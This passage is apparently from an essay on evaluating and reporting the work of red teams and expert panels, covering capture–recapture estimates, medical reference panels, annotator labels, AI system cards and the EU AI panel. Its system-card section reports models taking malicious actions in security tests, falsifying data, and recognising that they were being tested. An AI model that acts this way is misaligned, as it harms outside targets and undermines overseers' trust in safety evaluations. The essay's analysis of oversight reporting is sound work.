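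The experiments also provide good evidence for keeping weak members. Poor evaluators sometimes found hard problems, and good ones sometimes missed easy ones. If you know only what share of people noticed each problem, you can guess whether a particular person noticed it and be right 80% of the time. Ranking the evaluators from worst to best and the problems from easiest to hardest raises this only to 85%. Weak evaluators can therefore find problems that strong ones miss.

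Evaluators' performance in one evaluation also only partly predicted their performance in the next. When 34 students reviewed two similar telephone services, their results on one explained a third of the variation in their results on the other. Nielsen and Molich call this a very weak relationship, but it is a correlation of 0.57, which most researchers would call moderate. Past performance is useful for choosing testers, but not reliable enough to justify using only one.

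In *The evaluator effect in usability studies* (1998), Jacobsen, Hertzum and John had four evaluators analyse the same video recordings of people using a system. Together they reported 93 problems. All four evaluators noticed 20% of these, while 46% appeared on only one person's list. Hertzum and Jacobsen's *The evaluator effect* (2003) reviewed eleven studies and found that average agreement between two evaluators ranged from 5% to 65%. Evaluators differed substantially in what they found, whether they were novices or experienced. MeasuringU's *Is What You See What You Get?* puts average agreement at about 17% when evaluators also choose different methods, tasks and users.

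Agreement between two testers is the number of flaws both found divided by the number either found. Low agreement means something different in a search than on a rating panel, because both testers may be right about everything they report. If each independently finds half of a system's flaws, their agreement is only a third. If each finds 20%, it is 11%. Low agreement mainly shows that neither search was complete, which is a good reason to add more testers.

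### Estimating the flaws nobody found

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that failing to identify risks does not show that the risks are low, particularly when testers have limited access or resources. If several people search independently, the overlap between the flaws they find gives a rough estimate of how many remain undiscovered.

The method, called capture–recapture, comes from biologists who count animals. Suppose that tester A finds 30 flaws, tester B finds 20, and 15 are on both lists. B has found half of A's flaws. If B is equally likely to find any flaw, B's 20 finds should also be half of all the flaws, so there are 40 in total. Together the testers have found 35, which leaves five. The general formula is

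estimated total = (A's finds × B's finds) / finds in common

*Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) explains the assumptions of capture-recapture for software inspection, where people read code or design documents for mistakes. All flaws must be equally easy to find, and the inspectors must work independently. The table shows what happens in four invented cases, each with 100 real flaws.

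| | A finds | B finds | In common | Found in total | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is better than B at finding every flaw | 80 | 20 | 16 | 84 | 100 |
| Half the flaws are easy, half are hard | 50 | 50 | 41 | 59 | 61 |
| A and B specialize in different flaws | 50 | 50 | 16 | 84 | 156 |
| A tells B about 20 flaws | 40 | 60 | 36 | 64 | 67 |

Hard flaws cause the most dangerous error. In the second row, each tester has a 90% chance of finding each easy flaw and a 10% chance of finding each hard one. The testers mostly find the same easy flaws, so the formula gives an estimate of only two remaining flaws when there are 41. They also tend to miss the same flaws, much as judges on a panel with correlated errors tend to make the same mistakes.

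If one tester is better than the other at finding every flaw, as in the first row, the formula is not biased as long as the analyst knows who found what. Without names, the analyst knows only that 68 flaws had one finder and 16 had two. The analyst would then have to assume that the testers were equally good and found 50 flaws each, and would estimate the total at 50 × 50 / 16 = 156. Specialists cause the same overestimate even when the analyst has their names.

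A very weak tester causes a different problem because there is almost no overlap to measure. Take the tester with a 60% chance and one of those with a 2% chance, and let them search a system with 50 flaws. They should find about 30 flaws and one flaw. If the weak tester's single find is also on the strong tester's list, the formula gives a total of 30, so nothing appears to be missing. If it isn't, the formula divides by zero. Chapman's version of the formula avoids this by adding 1 to each count and subtracting 1 from the result:

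estimated total = (A's finds + 1) × (B's finds + 1) / (finds in common + 1) − 1

It gives 30 in the first case and 61 in the second. One lucky or unlucky find by the weakest member doubles the estimate.

El-Emam and Laitenberger simulated 48 combinations of inspector skill and flaw difficulty and recommended Chapman's version for pairs of inspectors. They judged it mainly by whether it led to the right decision about reinspecting a document, and a rough estimate can be enough for that. Suppose a company requires inspectors to find at least 57% of flaws. They find 20 out of 30, but the formula gives an estimated total of 24. The company correctly accepts the inspection, even though the estimate is 20% too low.

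Real inspections give more reason for caution. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) used inspections by software professionals working with NASA to test several versions of the method on documents with 15 to 29 known flaws. The estimates were generally too low, and no version was satisfactory with fewer than four inspectors. With three inspectors, one of the better versions typically underestimated the total number of flaws by 27%.

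Versions that allowed for some flaws being harder to find did better than the simplest version, while those that allowed only for differences in inspectors' skill generally did not. On these documents, at least, hard-to-find flaws seem to have caused more error than weak inspectors did.

Briand and colleagues also describe an older method, which Mills proposed in 1972. The organizers plant flaws in a program and count how many the testers find. They can use planted flaws to assess each tester as well as the whole search, much as seeded items can be used to assess raters. The main objection is that planted flaws tend to be easier to find than natural ones, so they make the testers look better than they are.

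Deciding whether two people have found the same flaw in a chatbot is also hard. Two harmful replies may have one cause or separate causes. Treating them as separate flaws reduces the overlap and raises the estimate, while combining them does the opposite. Even for the inspection documents, Briand and colleagues had two people merge different descriptions of the same mistake.

### Self-selection, prizes and unequal effort

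Competitors choose to take part, so their scores may not be typical of the people a developer would hire. The 2025 contest attracted highly skilled players and hundreds of registrants who solved nothing. A professional team could be more uniform, and its weakest member might still be better than most entrants. Tang and colleagues' volunteers were mostly undergraduates, and fewer than half of the contestants joined the study.

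Prizes and pay affect what people look for. The university contest awarded the same points for a task no matter how many others had already solved it, but a developer gains more from a new flaw than from the fiftieth report of an old one. Someone who excels at contest tasks may therefore be less useful on a red team than a slower person who looks where nobody else does.

Low scores are hard to interpret when entrants put in different amounts of effort. In the 2025 contest, 47 of the 217 active entrants never started the final task, so it is unknown whether they could have solved it. Counting attempts helps, but it measures effort imperfectly because one careful attempt may take longer than a dozen quick ones.

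Players also learn from one another. Once a successful technique spreads, people who copy it get the same credit as the person who invented it, and an analyst may mistake their finds for independent confirmation. The analyst can then underestimate how many flaws remain. In the last row of the table, A's tips to B uncover no new flaws but lower the estimated total from about 100 to 67.

Nielsen and Molich recommended that evaluators finish their own reports before comparing notes, because people who start out together may all search in the same way. Separate reports also record what each person found alone. But testers may spend time rediscovering the same flaws instead of building on a colleague's findings.

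## What oversight reports disclose about their panels

An organization that runs a panel can record each member's judgments, but outsiders see only what it publishes. Reports often omit even basic facts, such as how many people were on the panel or how they settled disagreements. But some recent reports on AI models include individual ratings or a dissenting view.

### Expert panels in medical research

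Researchers test a diagnostic tool by comparing its results with patients' correct diagnoses. When no other test can establish the correct diagnosis, they often ask a panel of experts to decide whether each patient has the condition. The researchers then treat the panel's decisions as correct, so the panel's mistakes can make the tool look better or worse than it is.

Kellerhuis, Jenniskens and colleagues (2025), in *Expert panel as reference standard procedure in diagnostic accuracy studies*, reviewed 318 such studies published between June 2012 and October 2022. In 31% of them, the diagnostic tool being evaluated was software such as AI. The typical panel had three experts, but 13% of the studies did not report how many experts they used. The table shows how the panels reached their decisions.

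| Method | Share of studies |
|---|---|
| Experts judged separately, and a fixed rule such as a majority vote combined their answers | 33% |
| Experts discussed every case | 27% |
| Experts judged separately, then discussed the cases they disagreed on | 11% |
| Experts judged separately, and another expert settled disagreements | 8% |
| Unclear or not reported | 21% |

In about one study in five, a reader can't tell whether a diagnosis came from independent agreement, a discussion or one person's casting vote. Only 5% of the studies recorded how certain the experts still were about each patient, so in the rest readers can't distinguish a hesitant diagnosis from a confident one.

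Some studies left out patients on whom the experts disagreed, which makes a tool look more accurate by removing the hardest cases. Suppose an AI tool assesses 100 patients. The experts agree on 80, and the tool gets 76 of these right. They disagree on the other 20, and the tool gets 12 of these right. Its accuracy is 88% for all the patients but 95% without the disputed ones.

Kellerhuis and colleagues recommend keeping these patients in the analysis. They also want every study to state how many experts were on the panel, their expertise, the information they had and what happened when they disagreed. These details would not reveal how any individual expert performed, but they would let readers judge how much weight the panel's verdict deserves.

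### Reports on AI tests and datasets

Developers often compare an AI model with a human baseline, the score that people achieve on the same test. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited the reports behind 101 tests for models that process images. Only 49 reports gave a human baseline, and just one of those stated how long people had to answer. Without that detail, a reader can't tell whether a model beat people who worked carefully or people who rushed.

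*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests related to chemical and biological risks, asks developers how many people were in the human baseline, what qualifications they had, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. Developers have to justify their summary figure only if it is neither the average nor the measure they used for the model. An average can fairly summarize a group without showing how far the best expert scored above the others.

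Datasets of human ratings raise the same problem on a larger scale. Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, describe four ways to publish them:

| What the dataset contains | What a reader can learn about the raters |
|---|---|
| One combined label per item | Nothing |
| The split of votes on each item | Which items they disagreed about |
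| Each rater's labels, under an anonymous code | Who regularly disagrees with whom |
| The same, with raters' backgrounds | Whether different groups judge differently |

The first is the most common. To see what it omits, the researchers compared individual raters with the majority label on eight tasks, using Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement. When judging whether a text expressed disgust, 27 of 82 raters had a kappa below 0.3. About a third of the 1,481 raters who judged whether a text was positive or negative had very low agreement with the majority.

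The majority label may still be right despite these figures, since some of the outlying raters may have been careless or misunderstood the task, as Prabhakaran and colleagues acknowledge. They also found that White raters agreed with the majority slightly more than Black raters did (0.42 against 0.37). That evidence is less reliable than it looks, because the statistical test used 2,390 scores from a dataset with only 1,481 raters, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

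Reporting the vote split is much better than reporting a single label, but it can still hide a weak or dissenting member. Suppose five people rate 100 items and every vote is 4 to 1. The same person may have dissented every time, or each of the five may have dissented on 20 items. In the first case, the dissenter is either badly mistaken or seeing something the others miss. Distinguishing the two cases requires records that link each rater's votes across items.

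### System cards from AI companies

AI companies publish system cards, documents that describe how they tested a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives an unusually open account of one expert panel. Specialists in biology and chemistry tested whether Mythos 5.1 could help someone develop weapons, and rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights like those of a world-leading expert). A chart shows each rating as a separate dot.

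Two of the chemists considered the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, a 3 on the scale, and a third gave it a 0. If these were the only chemists, their average score was 2, meaning that the model saves an expert meaningful time, though none of them gave it that score. The biologists' median score was also 2, so a report with one figure for each subject could have made the two groups look alike.

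The card doesn't explain the third chemist's score, but reporting it at least lets readers see that it needs explaining. The chemist may have used the model badly, noticed errors that the others missed, or chosen a scenario in which the model was weak.

Anthropic also reports that no expert has yet given any of its models a 4. This is more useful than an average, because a single expert receiving world-class help would be a serious warning even if everyone else found the model useless. Biologists who had tested both the new model and its predecessor, Mythos 5, rated the new one as equal or worse. This comparison is also good practice, because changes in the panel's membership can't explain the result.

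The same card describes an exercise in which five biologists, each paired with a specialist in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Two of the five teams had expertise in plant disease. Independent experts graded the plans. Those two teams scored slightly higher on average, but the best of the other three beat one of them on every measure. The card does not report how many graders there were or how well they agreed, although the result depends on their judgment.

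OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) separates its results by organization, including the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. In UK AISI's simulated security challenges, the model took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 runs when they ruled it out more clearly.

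Apollo found little misbehaviour in its tests. The model falsified data in only 17 of 10,000 runs of one task, compared with 36 of 100 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But Apollo warned that low rates like this were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment, because Apollo had only a few days for testing and the model often recognized that it was being tested. OpenAI's overview at the start of the card says the model is better aligned than its predecessor and mentions the problem of test awareness. It does not mention UK AISI's findings or Apollo's warning, which readers can find only in the separate results.

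The table compares these three exercises. It doesn't cover everything else in the two cards.

| | Anthropic: weapons experts | Anthropic: crop exercise | OpenAI: outside alignment tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel size | Not in the text | Five teams, unknown number of graders | Two organizations, unknown number of staff |
| Selection | Fields of expertise | Qualifications and specialties | Names of organizations only |
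| Individual results | A dot for each rating | A few comparisons between teams | Separate findings for each organization |
| Spread | Visible in the chart | Described in words | Not comparable, since the tests differed |
| Agreement | No figure | No figure for the graders | Not comparable |
| Dissent | One chemist's score of 0 | Two of nine participants did not call the task impossible without the model | Apollo's warning |

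Other descriptions are much vaguer. The summary of OpenAI's earlier card for GPT-5.6 refers collectively to "expert humans and external testers". When Google released Gemini 3, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complained that the company had not named the outside institutions that tested it. Names would let others ask those institutions whether they agreed with the company's account. Google has published model cards for several newer models, so the complaint may not apply to its current practice.

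### The EU's scientific panel

Public bodies must also choose whether to publish disagreement. The EU's scientific panel on AI has 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules for general-purpose AI models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the Commission announced the panel's members on June 1, 2026.

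The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out how the panel works. If the panel suspects that a model poses a serious risk, it can send the AI Office a "qualified alert", which may lead to an investigation. A majority of all members, at least 31 of the 60, must support the alert. Only a third, or 20, need to support a request for documents from a company, though the AI Office can refuse the request.

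If the panel's 12 specialists in computer security believed that a model was dangerous and the other 48 members were unconvinced, the alert would fail. The regulation doesn't require the panel to publish the vote or the specialists' reasons. The AI Office would probably hear about the disagreement, since it helps run the panel's secretariat, but the public might not.

The European Commission says a majority is required because an alert could have consequences for the company. That is a good reason to set a high threshold for action, but a weaker one for keeping a minority's views private, because publishing them would not trigger an investigation.

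The regulation requires the panel to publish its members' names and declarations of interest, along with its opinions and recommendations, apart from confidential material. It leaves the details of voting to the panel's rules of procedure, which must also be public. Those rules could provide for minority opinions, and could also allow a "silence procedure", in which members who don't respond count as agreeing.

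The European Artificial Intelligence Board, a separate body made up of EU governments, already uses such a procedure. Under its rules, a member who doesn't answer a written vote in time is treated as having tacitly agreed (European Artificial Intelligence Board, 2024). If 10 of the 27 governments object and the other 17 don't reply, the document passes 17 to 10, although nobody has actively supported it. The Board must publish minutes that summarize its discussions, so some disagreement will be visible, but its rules don't provide for minority opinions alongside its decisions.

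Climate scientists have debated the drawbacks of consensus for longer. *The Limits of Consensus* (Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues, 2007), a short article in *Science*, argued that the emphasis on consensus in reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) drew attention to the expected outcome, and that policymakers then anchored on the published numbers. It argued that more extreme possibilities, which the consensus might exclude or understate, received too little attention. Grist, which published long extracts, highlighted sea-level rise as an area where the consensus probably underestimated the danger.

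The article also supports the case for consensus. Oppenheimer and colleagues credit a conclusion in the IPCC's first report with helping to start negotiations on the UN's climate convention. They considered consensus less important by 2007 because climate science had become generally credible. A new panel on AI may still need a clear joint statement to get governments' attention, but it can also describe what its members disagree about.

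### What a consensus can hide

A majority vote can overrule a correct warning when only one member has the relevant knowledge. Suppose that nine people review chatbot answers for dangerous content. One is a specialist who recognizes 90% of dangerous answers, and the other eight each recognize 30%. If they judge independently, the majority recognizes only 18% of dangerous answers. The specialist is right but outvoted on 73% of the dangerous answers.

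Publishing the votes would reveal almost all of these warnings, because 99% of the dangerous answers get at least one flag. But it would also create many false alarms. If each of the nine reviewers wrongly flags 5% of safe answers, 37% of safe answers get at least one flag. Readers could judge the answers much better if they knew which votes were the specialist's, because the specialist flags 90% of dangerous answers and only 5% of safe ones. Vote counts are therefore less useful than records that identify each member by a code and state that member's expertise.

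Readers may also put too much trust in a unanimous verdict. Kohli's nine AI judges were wrong on about 9% of the items on which they all agreed. Human unanimity can be equally misleading if the panel discussed each case first, as 27% of the medical panels did. Readers can't tell from the final verdict alone whether three doctors reached it independently or two of them talked the third out of a different diagnosis. Recording each member's judgment before the discussion would show which happened.

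The departure of one strong member can also go unnoticed, which is particularly misleading when a company compares successive models. The earlier team of 20 testers, one of them far stronger than the rest, should find about 36 of a model's 50 flaws. If the strong tester leaves and the next model also has 50 flaws, the remaining 19 testers should find about 16. If the company reported that a team of almost the same size had found less than half as many flaws, readers would reasonably conclude that the new model was safer.

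### What disaggregated reporting would contain

Disaggregated reporting means publishing results member by member, or their spread, alongside the combined figure. A useful report on a panel would include:

- the number of people who started and finished the work, how the organization chose them, and how much each one did
- each member's judgments under an anonymous code, including any first judgments that later changed in discussion
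- each member's accuracy on items with known answers, or consistency on repeated items if there are no known answers, with the margin of error
- the rule for combining judgments, and whether another reasonable rule would change the result
- any dissenting view, with the dissenter's reasons and relevant expertise

A red team's report should show how many attempts each person made, how many flaws each found, and how many of those nobody else found.

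Organizations can disclose some of this without publishing anyone's individual record. They could recalculate the result with each member removed in turn and publish the lowest and highest figures. For the team of 20 testers, removing a weak tester would lower the chance of finding a flaw from 73% to 72%, while removing the strong one would lower it to 32%. That range would show, without identifying anyone, that the team depends heavily on one person.

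### Objections and replies

Privacy is the most obvious problem. An anonymous code offers little protection on a panel of three chemists if their colleagues know who took part and can guess who gave the 0. Background information makes people easier to identify. In one dataset that Prabhakaran and colleagues analysed, only two raters identified as Middle Eastern and only one as non-binary. The researchers favour publishing individual labels, preferably anonymously, but recommend adding raters' backgrounds only when a developer can do so responsibly.

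Developers can reduce the risk by using broad categories and leaving out very small groups. They can also give the full record to an independent auditor and publish only the auditor's summary. Giving members new codes for each model would make them harder to identify, but outsiders could then no longer check whether the same people tested two models. Developers could solve this by stating how many members tested both and reporting those members' results separately.

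Publication might also change how people judge. Testers who depend on a company for work may avoid giving harsh scores that the company can trace to them, and experts may follow the majority to protect their reputations. The published judgments would then agree more closely but contain less independent information. It would help to collect scores before any discussion and to have an outside organization hold the list that links codes to names. But secrecy doesn't remove the pressure entirely, because a lone dissenter in a private meeting still faces the other members. Some people may find it easier to dissent if they know their reasons will appear in the report.

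Individual scores can also be very noisy. Suppose 20 raters are all 70% accurate and each answers ten items with known answers. There is a 62% chance that at least one scores 40% or lower, and a 44% chance that at least one gets a perfect score. Because the raters are equally accurate, a table ranking them by score would reflect only chance.

A rater who gets seven of ten items right has a 95% confidence interval of about 40% to 89%, which is too wide to distinguish a poor rater from an excellent one. With 70 right out of 100, the interval narrows to about 60% to 78%. When raters have judged only a few items, an organization can publish the spread of scores without ranking anyone. It can also test whether the differences are larger than chance would produce, as Cooke and colleagues did by scrambling experts' answers.

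Finally, people can quote a dissenting view out of context. A company could play down a model's dangers by citing the chemist who gave it a 0, and a critic could cite the two who compared it to a knowledgeable expert. Publishing all the ratings can't prevent this, but it lets anyone check how many members held each view and why. If a company publishes only the average, outsiders can't check whether it is a fair summary.
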